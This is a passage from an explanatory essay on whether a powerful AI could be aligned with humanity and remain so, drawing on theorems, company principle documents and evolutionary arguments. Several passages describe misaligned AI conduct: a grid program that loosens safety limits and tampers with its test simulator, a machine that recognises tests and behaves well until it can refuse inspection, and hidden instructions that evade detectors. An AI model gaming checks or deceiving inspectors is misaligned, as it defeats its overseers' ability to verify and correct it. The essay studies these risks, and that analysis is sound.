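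The table also shows why early success can mislead. A machine that starts with 2 of *x* and 8 of *y* makes people better off until it reaches 5 of each. If its builders stopped testing there, they would conclude that income was an excellent measure of welfare.

This argument assumes that income and friendship compete for the same resources. If lonely people earned less, a machine pursuing income would protect friendship, but only as long as it needed people's work, as with Alexander's slave owner.

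### Two theorems about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the person's welfare rises with each of them. The person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot keeps changing the world to score better on its goal. If the world eventually settles into a stable state, every attribute that the goal doesn't mention ends up at its floor.

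Life at the floor might be bearable, so the main theorem needs two more conditions. First, for any level of welfare, the possible worlds that are at least that good must form a compact set, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. Under these conditions, the robot will eventually push welfare to or below any given level, whatever method it uses to pursue its goal. In the square-root version of the budget example, people still have a welfare of 3.16 when *y* reaches zero, but in the logarithmic version, welfare falls without limit as *y* approaches zero.

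Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, but they measure only the first two. At first the site improves overall. Then the gains level off, and eventually everyone is worse off than at the start. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers measure.

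Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in its score would be a real improvement. This is hard to arrange when nobody knows what the unmentioned attributes are, and it can leave the robot with little to do. In the budget example, a robot that had to keep *y* at 8 could never raise *x* above 2.

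The other remedy is for the person to keep changing the goal. A person who watched the machine move the budget one unit at a time would welcome each change until it reached five of each, and would then tell it to stop. This person must notice when *y* has fallen too far, but doesn't have to foresee it or write it down beforehand. For this to work reliably in the model, the machine must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with people's ability to change its goal. These conditions are demanding, but meeting them is much easier than writing a complete list.

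A later theorem gives more reason for pessimism about fixed goals. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a goal would have to contain before a very capable machine could safely maximise it. They consider only goals defined by outcomes, such as curing a disease, and not those defined by actions, such as imitating what a person would do. Their analysis applies whether engineers write the goal by hand, train a system to infer it from people's choices, or derive it from written principles.

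Their running example is a program that manages a power grid's software. Its makers reward it for having few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the program loosens the limits and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The makers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but, as with Schmachtenberger's hundred measures, there are too many other tricks to forbid them all in advance.

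The theorem gives a minimum for the information needed, which is roughly the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the goal has to identify. The goal has to identify more than one because the machine may find that it can't bring about a particular outcome and will need alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a program like this might take terabytes, and that it might need millions or billions of alternatives, which is more information than anyone could supply.

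The total depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest case analysed, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the machine can bring about one outcome in a million, and people want a safe result 99 per cent of the time. The minimum is then about ten million bits, or 1.2 megabytes, about as much text as two novels. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer than one in a thousand. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others, or at best something about a known group of similar outcomes. People generalise much better than this. For example, someone who knows that poisoning the water in Paris would be bad doesn't need separate instructions about Lyon.

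Marklund and colleagues also prove that a goal containing very little information can still be useful if the machine is not too capable. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In the budget example, such a machine would be too weak to push *x* much beyond five. A cautious builder can therefore benefit from an imperfect goal by limiting the machine's power, but this solution doesn't work for a Gardener, which has to be more powerful than everybody else combined.

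### Whether humanity is something a machine could align with

Jordan Hall, the Game B co-founder, has an objection that would apply even to a complete list. The description of his 2025 appearance on Rutt's podcast, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, calls alignment with humanity "by definition impossible". Hall's own reasoning, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Jordan Hall on AI, the Commons, and the Church*, is more qualified.

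Hall argues that a machine can be aligned only with something that has a soul. An individual has one, but humanity is an abstraction and doesn't. Rutt objects that Aristotle used the word "soul" for whatever organises a living thing and keeps it going, and that a society might have a soul in that sense. Hall answers that a community has a soul because its members share practices and values that make them a whole, as the worship of Athena once did for the Athenians, but that only procedures hold a society together. Since a society isn't even aligned with itself, he thinks trying to align AI with it by technical methods is a category error.

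Hall illustrates the difference with two coffee shops. In one, a small-town owner knows her customers by name, neighbours talk, and some of the young people who meet there marry. In the other, a chain outlet in Manhattan, strangers buy drinks and avoid eye contact. The chain still does everything an accountant would measure. He thinks markets and states generally weaken community in the same way, and that powerful AI would do it much faster.

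He allows that a machine could in principle align with humanity if everyone first formed a single community, but he doesn't expect that to happen in time. His claim that alignment is impossible therefore depends on how he defines humanity and alignment, and anyone who rejects the idea of a collective soul can reject it. For now he would rather give each person their own AI.

A less mystical version of the problem has been known since the eighteenth century. Suppose three people must decide what to do with a piece of land. Ann's first choice is a forest, then a farm, then a town. Ben's is a farm, then a town, then a forest. Cal's is a town, then a forest, then a farm. Two of them prefer the forest to the farm, two prefer the farm to the town, and two prefer the town to the forest. The group therefore has no first choice, even though each member knows exactly what they want.

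A machine could still serve all three by dividing the land, or by following a procedure that they all accept as fair, as courts and parliaments do for people who disagree. But somebody has to choose the procedure, and different procedures favour different people. The same cycle can also occur in a small community with a strong shared faith, so Hall's distinction doesn't remove the difficulty.

### Goals that nobody has to list

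The best reply to Schmachtenberger is that builders could specify how to find out what matters instead of listing everything that does. A person who leaves money to "whatever charity my daughter chooses" has given clear instructions without knowing the charity's name.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed in 2004, is the most ambitious goal of this kind. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act only where these wishes agreed. If Ann, Ben and Cal still disagreed about the land after learning everything relevant, the machine would leave it alone. It would protect soil and pollinators if people who thought harder would care about them, even if nobody today had listed them.

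This answers the argument from finite lists, because a short description can refer to something very long. But somebody must still decide whose wishes count and what "thinking better" means, and a small difference in either could change the result. Schmachtenberger's own goal is the thriving of all life, while Yudkowsky's procedure starts from human wishes, so other animals would matter only as much as improved humans thought they should. Also, nobody knows how to train a machine to carry out the procedure.

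A more modest idea, championed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine learns people's preferences from their behaviour and never assumes it has finished learning. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that an action has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 per cent chance of being worth minus 20. Acting without asking is worth 4 on average. If the machine first asks somebody who can tell which case is real and can switch it off, the average rises to 8, because that person will prevent the harm.

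The machine has less reason to ask people as their judgement gets worse. If the person in this example picks wrongly one time in three, asking is worth no more than acting alone. A machine that understood its options far better than people did might conclude that it had little to gain from asking them. If its builders still wanted it to accept correction, they would have to give it some other reason.

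### Principles and judgment

Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved some way from rules towards judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and it explains its reasons so that Claude can understand them and ideally agree. By good values it means real care for others and the practical wisdom to act on it, rather than a fixed set of correct values.

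Anthropic accepts that rules are predictable, that they make violations easy to see, and that a clever user can't so easily talk a model out of following them. It therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where a mistake would be disastrous, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. But it worries that a rigid rule can teach the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wouldn't benefit the person, Claude might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

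Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical principles for the present, because training is unreliable and could give a model harmful values. Claude may disagree with a decision, but it shouldn't undermine the appropriate people's ability to stop or correct it, even when it is confident it is right. They expect that parts of the constitution will later look mistaken, perhaps deeply, and intend to keep revising it. This approach is close to the remedy of changing the goal over time, and it doesn't depend on the machine calculating that people know better.

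In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) that OpenAI added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

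Both companies use ordinary words such as "care" and rely on the model to know what those words mean, rather than trying to list everything that matters. This is reasonable, because a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has seen people use "care" in situations that nobody at either company has thought of. Schmachtenberger's hunger agency went wrong because its managers had only a number to go by. A model that understood the principle behind the number could warn them about the soil.

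Training still relies on measurement, however. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly to create training data and to rank responses. A ranking is a score, and training changes the model so that it scores better. Anything the ranking doesn't capture is like *y* in the budget example. If the ranking doesn't separate caring answers from those that merely sound caring, training may well produce a model that only sounds caring. This is why Marklund and colleagues include rewards based on a constitution among the fixed goals that their theorem covers.

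The examples used in training and testing therefore matter a great deal. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice, and complained that many of the new examples have answers that several principles would support at once. Such examples can't teach a model what to do when the principles conflict, and they give it little guidance on the cases Schmachtenberger fears, in which an option looks excellent by every stated standard but is still wrong. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new document, and that it is exploring new training methods to help them learn the principles.

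So the companies have partly answered the objection, though it still applies, less severely, to the training process. Engineers usually stop training long before a model has found every flaw in the score, and they often penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with. People then use a model whose settings are fixed and which may not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it could still behave as if it were pursuing a dangerous goal. These protections limit how strongly a model is optimised for an imperfect score. They are reassuring for an assistant that people can retrain next month, but much less so for a machine with the power to rule everyone. Researchers working on Full-Stack Alignment, which extends alignment from AI to institutions, share this dissatisfaction with simple scores.

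### What ants could ask of people

Both correction and good judgment become harder to rely on when a machine has options that people can't understand. No one can give a direct example of such an option, since anyone who could describe it would understand it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer therefore imagines ants who have made humans serve their interests, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He assumes that the technical problem is solved and the humans do what the ants asked, and he writes seven short memoirs by these humans, each of whom obeys in a different way.

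In the simplest memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never develop medicine because no ant could ask for it, so the colonies die when a disease arrives. In another, the humans feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the ants. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they don't know what a farm is.

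Restrictions that prevent such disasters also prevent a lot of help. Humans who are allowed only to give advice can't explain infection to an ant. If they are allowed only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use a fungicide. In the sixth memoir, the humans are allowed to do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged. They fill the galaxy with laboratories devoted to the anthill's safety, while the ants stay on Earth and never find out whether they would have liked to leave.

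The last memoir is closest to coherent extrapolated volition. A council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that some would want to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly, so engineers build the spaceship. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from a real ant that its wishes might tell us nothing about what real ants want. The council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

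If there are facts about right and wrong that any sufficiently intelligent being could discover, people might feel more comfortable leaving these decisions to the machine. Conitzer points out that they might still dislike what it discovered, for example if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with lizards. If there are no such facts, the machine has no other basis for deciding when human concepts don't give an answer. He suggests that aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it well would require solving all the problems of philosophy. He doesn't think this makes the work hopeless, since computer scientists often find good enough solutions to problems they can't solve perfectly.

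The analogy probably exaggerates the gap, because people, unlike ants, can ask questions and use language to form new concepts. Patients agree to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it works, because a doctor can tell them that they will sleep and then wake up. Similarly, a superintelligence could often describe the results of a plan in familiar terms, even if nobody could understand the plan itself. Conitzer considers whether people could learn to understand such a machine with enough help, but he sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important.

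People don't need to settle that question to end the traps Alexander describes. They already know what it means for a laboratory to stop racing or for a fish farmer to install a filter, and they could tell whether a machine had enforced the rule. The danger Conitzer describes becomes serious when the machine must also decide what the future should contain. The machine may need to cut off a laboratory within hours, but it can do so under a rule that people have already debated for years. Changes to the rules could wait until people had seen the results and had time to object. A Gardener that accepted this limit would have to give up any improvement whose results people couldn't judge. It would also have to keep to the limit as it grew more capable, which Landry thinks no machine could do forever.

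## The objection that alignment could not last

Landry argues that a superintelligence would end up destroying people even if a careful laboratory won the race to build it, nobody captured it, and its goal was one that people would endorse after long thought. Machines that can repair and copy themselves would evolve over the centuries, he says, and nobody could stop this because neither people nor the machines could predict the changes well enough to correct them. He made this case to Rutt in March 2023, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*.

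### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry introduces the problem of prediction with a hypothetical message from an alien civilisation. Before anyone reads it, a security analyst would want to know whether it could do harm, as a computer virus does. The same problem arises when a virus scanner checks an email attachment, and it would arise if a program checked an AI for alignment.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has that property. Behaviour here means what a program outputs for each input, or whether it outputs anything at all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover the way a program is written. Anyone can check whether a program's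 description has more than a hundred states by counting them, but safety depends on what the program does.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop or run forever. For any harmless program P, we could write a second program that runs P and then, if P stops, does something dangerous. The second program is dangerous exactly when P stops, so a perfect safety checker could be used to tell whether P stops. Since nothing can do that for every P, a perfect checker can't exist.

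Landry concludes, much more broadly, that nobody can predict what an AI system will do, even in principle. When Rutt suggests that the theorem rules out any algorithm for judging whether an AI is aligned with humanity, Landry agrees. In fact, it rules out only an algorithm that gives the right answer for every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point in reply to a paper that had used the theorem much as Landry does. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

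A checker can also get around the theorem by approving only programs it can prove safe. It would refuse all the rest, including some harmless ones, just as a wary analyst could leave the alien message unread. A Gardener could police other people's software this way, though people would lose some useful programs.

### Building a machine that people can check

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that engineers should build AI from parts already proved safe, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished machine. A basic neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes, and an inspector could in principle test every input. In practice there are far too many to test, because even a 1,000-bit input, about two lines of text, has far more possible values than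 the observable universe has atoms.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any that fail with a harmless default. The combined system's outputs are then certain to pass the check. But engineers would still have to write a check that captured what people value, and Schmachtenberger's argument from finite measures applies to the check as much as to the machine.

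The guarantee can also fail when a company turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop, so that each output leads to another input. The loop might never finish, and the judge has assessed only single outputs. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the agent stops, but checking everything it might do before then could still take far too long. CSER similarly suggests designing an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs as part of its own work.

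How much of this applies to real machines is still disputed. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, denies that Rice's theorem applies in general to traits such as being moral or contained. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, but argues that a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use is unlikely. That more modest claim seems right, and it still matters here because a Gardener's work would be about as open-ended as work can be, and nobody has built anything like a Gardener from proven parts.

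### Five things a controller has to do

Landry has other reasons for thinking that control is impossible. To make an AI safe, he says, people would have to know its inputs, model what happens inside it, predict its outputs, compare them with a standard of safety, and prevent the unsafe ones. He thinks each of these steps is sometimes impossible, and that failing at even one would ruin the whole effort. Some of the obstacles he has in mind are mathematical, and others are physical, such as the limits that quantum mechanics places on measurement.

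Engineers can't do these things perfectly for a bridge either. They don't know the weight of every lorry that will cross it or the exact strength of every bolt, so they design it to hold much more than they expect it to carry. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees without predicting the weather, because it responds faster than the weather changes the room's temperature. Landry therefore has to show that the remaining errors would be large enough to matter, not just that some would remain.

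Defenders of his theory try to show this in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary whose writer takes no side on whether the theory is true. They point to a Boeing 737 Max that lost a panel in flight in January 2024 because bolts were missing, even though two earlier crashes had given the company every reason to tighten its controls. They say control fails wherever an intelligent controller forgot to check. After an air accident, engineers learn what else to check. But a machine that keeps learning also keeps creating new things to check, so there may always be something nobody has thought of.

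The missing bolts got past several layers of inspection, but that doesn't show that such errors build up until control collapses. Flying has become far safer over the decades even though aircraft have become more complicated. Landry needs his argument about evolution to explain why a machine's small errors would all push it in the same direction.

### Selection without a plan

AI safety researchers commonly argue that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, because money, computers and staying switched on would help it achieve that goal. They call this instrumental convergence. The AI would seek power as part of its own plan, so its builders might prevent this by giving it different goals.

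Landry's theory is called substrate-needs convergence, where a substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon in a chip or carbon compounds in a body. *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes a population of machines that no longer needs people to maintain it. According to the theory, evolutionary pressure would gradually push these machines to expand, without any plan, until they had made the Earth uninhabitable for living things.

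Landry compares the machines to the first cells, which had no wish to reproduce. Rutt objects that plenty of early cells probably couldn't reproduce, and Landry answers that those cells aren't here any more. Rutt then restates the argument with 10,000 simple general AIs in 2050. Most have no tendency to grow or improve themselves, but a few do, and by 2100 those few dominate. Landry agrees that this is what he means, and says it would hold even if the machines were a tenth as smart as people.

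People would start the process themselves. Engineers tired of replacing a part that corrodes would design one that lasts longer, making the machines slightly better at persisting. Chip factories already keep people out of clean rooms as much as they can, because dust and moisture ruin the chips. Once machines could do a job, nobody would pay to learn it. Landry expects the handover to take two or three human generations, slowly enough that no single step would alarm anyone.

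Rutt asks whether an agreement could prevent this by banning machines from modifying themselves or growing without human direction. Landry thinks it would work for a while, but that companies and armies in a multipolar trap would get around the restrictions because they gain by letting machines do more. People might stop each violation when they found it, but the machines would keep whatever they had gained in the meantime.

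A singleton could end the competition between companies and armies, so the theory also has to explain why selection would continue inside a single machine. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* treats a superintelligence as a population of components, any of which might spread at the expense of the whole, as a cancer does in a body. It argues in the first four of its nine steps that no system can foresee every effect of its own repairs and upgrades, that some altered components will happen to favour growth, and that selection will favour those components. The fifth step is that holding them back would take more control than any system could have. In the remaining steps, it concludes that the machine's original goals would give way to whatever its components needed, and that living things couldn't survive this.

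### A one per cent advantage

Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation. Let *x* be a variant's share of the population, *f* its growth rate, and *F* the average growth rate of the whole population. The share then changes over time at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *F*)

so a variant gains ground whenever it grows faster than average. If there are only two kinds of machine, and one grows faster than the other by *s* per generation, this becomes

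d*x*/d*t* = *sx*(1 − *x*)

With an advantage of 1 per cent, *s* is 0.01, and the ratio of the variant to all other machines rises by about 1 per cent each generation. If the variant starts as one machine in a million, that ratio has to grow a millionfold for the variant to make up half the population. This takes ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.01 generations, or about 1,380.

| Generations | Variant's share of all machines |
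|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 690 | 0.1% |
| 1,380 | 50% |
| 2,070 | 99.9% |

Halfway through the time it takes to reach parity, the variant is still only one machine in a thousand. An inspector who examined a hundred machines at random would miss it nine times out of ten.

How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. With a 1 per cent advantage, software that copied itself every day would reach parity in less than four years, but factories that replaced their equipment every four years would need about 5,500. Landry has estimated that self-sufficient machines could wipe out the living world in less than 500 years. At that advantage, even reaching parity in 500 years would require a new generation about every four months, which is easy for software and much harder for the heavy equipment that makes chips. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage would need only 138 generations to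 reach parity.

The same equation can include correction. If inspectors remove 2 per cent of the variant in each generation, its 1 per cent advantage becomes a 1 per cent disadvantage and the variant dwindles. If accidents kept producing one new copy for every million machines each generation, the variant's share would settle at about one in ten thousand. Landry tells Rutt that engineering could never make the barrier perfect, but an imperfect barrier is enough if it removes dangerous variants faster than they spread.

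This assumes that inspectors can recognise the variant. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the theory from Landry and has done much to explain it to AI safety researchers, argues that inspection favours variants that inspectors can't detect. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in much the same way. Inspectors can't remove a variant they can't detect, so it regains its full 1 per cent advantage.

But a machine could also limit the spread of variants it couldn't detect. Suppose it rebuilt all its components from a protected master copy every hundred generations. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage could multiply its share by only about 2.7 before the next rebuilding wiped it out. The machine would still have to protect the master copy and the rebuilding equipment from the same kind of change.

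### A singleton that copies itself exactly

Bostrom argued that only a singleton could stop evolution from favouring creatures nobody would value, and one of Ellen's critics uses similar reasoning against Landry's theory. In this critic's view, an aligned superintelligence in sole charge would see that selection threatened its goals and would make sure that its own decisions, not selection, determined the state of the world.

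Selection happens only among things that vary, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates, and a singleton could interfere with all three. It could make almost perfect digital copies. If three copies of a file each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in the same place, two or more will be wrong there about three times in a trillion, so going with the majority nearly always restores the original. A worn part wouldn't pass on its wear, because the factory would build the replacement from a blueprint. The singleton would also decide how many of each part to build, so no part could multiply just because it was good at lasting.

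Ellen accepts that error correction is very reliable for individual bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, where the software isn't constantly changing. But Ellen doubts that these methods would work for a large neural network that keeps learning, or for an entire automated economy. A flipped bit is an error because it differs from the original, but learning also changes a network, so somebody has to decide whether the change is harmful. Ellen adds that a more intelligent machine would have more components, and that the possible interactions between them would multiply much faster than the components, so greater intelligence might create problems faster than it solved them.

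Elephants are some evidence against this last point. They have far more cells that could turn cancerous than people do, yet they seem to die of cancer less often. One likely reason is that they carry many copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. But elephants evolved this protection because those that died young of cancer left fewer descendants. A singleton would have no population of rivals in which better protection could evolve, so it would have to design the protection itself before it needed it. This resembles Hanson's worry that a single world system would decay because nothing could replace it.

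A singleton that never changed might resist selection for a very long time but fail when it met something new. One that kept learning could adapt, but it would have to learn about the world without changing its values. It might keep its goals in a protected copy and let only its knowledge change. Nobody knows how to do this in today's neural networks, where the same numbers store both goals and knowledge. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't prove that no machine could solve it.

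The theory's advocates claim to have a proof, but *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves the fifth step unproved, and Ellen agrees that it is the crux. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that the reasoning was unfamiliar and that people would need to understand its general shape before the formal version could help them. Ellen compared it to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also needed new methods. The fifth step remains a conjecture until other people can check it, though new mathematics can take years to explain.

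Another reader suspected that any such proof would need infinite time. The summary's writer denied this, and Landry told Rutt that he didn't see how the risk over the next thousand years could be less than 99.99 per cent. Even a small risk per century adds up to a large one over time if it never falls. But if a singleton started with a risk of 1 per cent a century and halved it every century, the total would never go above about 2 per cent. To show that disaster is certain, Landry would have to show that a superintelligence couldn't keep getting better at preventing it.

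### Whether people and machines could share a planet

Even if machines came to serve their own growth, people would die out only if the machines left them nowhere to live. The theory's defenders say that machines and living things need incompatible conditions, since making chips takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But people live near chip factories, because the walls keep the heat and chemicals in.

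Competition for space is a better reason to worry. People have destroyed the habitats of many animals by building farms and roads, without wishing the animals harm, and Landry points out that no animal can stop a bulldozer. People at least have a selfish reason to protect the living world, because they would starve without it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that machines would have no such reason.

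One critic answers that machines could use the rest of the solar system instead. Ellen replies that a population of machines wouldn't make that decision as a group. Some would stay behind, save the resources needed to leave, and multiply. The critic then points to the cows in India, which most Hindus have chosen not to eat for many centuries. Ellen says that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, and that people and cows need nearly the same conditions to live. Nearly every machine would also have to show the same restraint, because a few that didn't could kill everyone.

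The argument about living space is strong if there are many independent machines, but much weaker if there is a singleton. A singleton that could control its own parts could set aside land for people and stop every part from using it. The argument therefore depends on the same unproved step as the argument about selection.

### A machine that foresaw its own corruption

If people can work out that a superintelligence wouldn't stay aligned, an aligned superintelligence could presumably work it out too. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that it would then shut itself down, and compares it to a villager who has spent years protecting his neighbours. A werewolf bites him, and he learns that he will kill them all at the next full moon. The commenter expects him to kill himself first and, if he is capable enough, to make sure that no werewolf ever bites anyone again.

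Landry objects that the story assumes what he denies, that a machine would care about people and go on caring. A machine that decided it couldn't stay aligned with people might stop trying and pursue some other goal. Ellen adds that its components might already have changed too much to carry out a decision to shut down. The summary's writer thinks a machine that had never left the laboratory could shut down fairly easily, but one that had already spread across the world would leave behind the components that were hardest to switch off if it tried to shut down.

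The commenter may be right that a good machine would rather die than become dangerous, but that doesn't make the Gardener a solution to coordination failure. If Landry's theory is correct and the machine acts as the villager would, people survive but remain in their multipolar traps, without the machine that was going to free them.

### Knowing whether an AI is aligned

An AI could be aligned without anyone being able to tell. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a machine could be safe even if nobody could prove it within the formal system they were using. In practice, a greater worry is that a dangerous machine could pass every test.

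How much people learn from a test depends on how likely a misaligned machine is to pass it. Suppose inspectors think a machine is as likely to be aligned as not, and an aligned machine always passes. If a misaligned machine would pass only one time in ten, a pass raises the chance that the machine is aligned from 50 to 91 per cent. If a misaligned machine can recognise the test and passes nineteen times in twenty, a pass raises the chance only to 51 per cent. Repeating the test adds little, because the machine can recognise it each time.

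A machine that recognises a test may behave the same way outside it, but inspectors need evidence besides the test that it does. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes don't.

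Even a machine that never pretends can pass many tests and still be too dangerous to trust with the world. If it passes 10,000 tests without a failure, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000, but only in situations like those they tested. A Gardener that made a million decisions a day could still fail up to about 300 times a day.

Developers can also watch an AI while it works, often by having another AI review its actions and written reasoning. In tests of new models, the institute's researchers tracked the properties that make this possible. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Outside attackers add a further difficulty because they can hide malicious instructions in the material an AI agent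 reads. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites work by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which programs meant to detect such instructions did about as well as guessing against attacks that manipulated the context.

Inspectors would have to judge a Gardener before it became powerful enough to refuse inspection, and a machine that planned to misbehave afterwards would have every reason to behave well until then. Even if they judged it correctly, they would still need a reason to trust the versions it built over the following centuries, when people might no longer be able to inspect anything.

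## AI that enforces agreements without ruling

Some researchers think AI could make promises reliable without governing anybody. Programs could bind themselves to agreements, or negotiate them, while companies, countries and individuals kept their own power. If that worked, Schmachtenberger could accept it as a way to avoid both catastrophe and dystopia, because he objects to a central system, not to agreements. Much depends on who can enforce the agreements.

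### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz asked what would happen if players in a game sent programs to play for them, and each program could read the other's code before moving. In the laboratory example, where each laboratory gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race, laboratory A could send a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and races otherwise. If B sends the same program, both hold back and get 3, but if B sends any other program, A races and B gets at most 2. Neither laboratory can do better by switching programs, so Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium.

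Laboratories A and B each submit a program, and the two programs determine the laboratories' moves, so no higher authority has to collect fines. Unlike a promise, B's program can't change once A's program has read it.

Demanding identical code makes the agreement fragile, because one extra space in B's program would set off a race. In 2014 a group that included Yudkowsky published a sturdier version, in which each program looks for a mathematical proof that the other will hold back, and holds back if it finds one. Two such programs will both hold back, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, which states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs hold back". If it had a proof, each program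 would find the proof and hold back, and the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore does have a proof, so both programs find it and hold back.

As long as the logic is sound, nobody can exploit such a program, because it never holds back against one that races. Critch later proved that the method works for programs with limited time to search. Caspar Oesterheld found a simpler method that needs no proofs. In, say, 5 per cent of cases, his program holds back without checking the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the move. Each simulation may start another, but the 5 per cent chance eventually ends the chain, and two of these programs always hold back. A laboratory that always raced against one would average 2.1 points, instead of the 3 it would get by holding back.

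The agreement can still be unfair. Suppose A uses its program to demand a deal in which A races alone 40 per cent of the time and both hold back the rest of the time. A then averages 3.4 points and B 2.2. B still does better by accepting than by racing, which would earn it 2. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any bargain that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself, so whoever commits first may be able to take most of the gain.

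A bigger practical difficulty is knowing which program the other laboratory is running. Laboratory A could publish one program and use another, and reading the billions of numbers in a neural network reveals much less than reading ordinary code. The program also has to control the decision to race, because if the head of laboratory A can overrule it, laboratory B can't tell from reading it whether A will race.

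However, that control can be very narrow. The program might decide only whether a data centre may start a training run above a certain size. The objection from concentrated power mostly fails here, because A's program can't give B orders and neither laboratory depends on a ruler's goodwill. Landry's objection is also weaker, because a program with one small job doesn't need to keep learning.

*Treaty-Following AI* applies a similar idea to countries. Each government's AI agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. Each country's own machines would then enforce the treaty. Other countries would have to check that the agents worked this way, and a government could still give the forbidden work to people, or to older machines without the restriction. But as governments hand more of their work to AI, breaking a treaty without AI's help should get harder.

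Outsiders are a problem for all such schemes. If laboratories A and B bind themselves to hold back and C stays out, C can race ahead of them. A and B could make their restraint depend on C's, but then a single refusal sends everybody back to racing. If ten laboratories each independently have a 95 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all ten do is about 60 per cent.

### Merging goals

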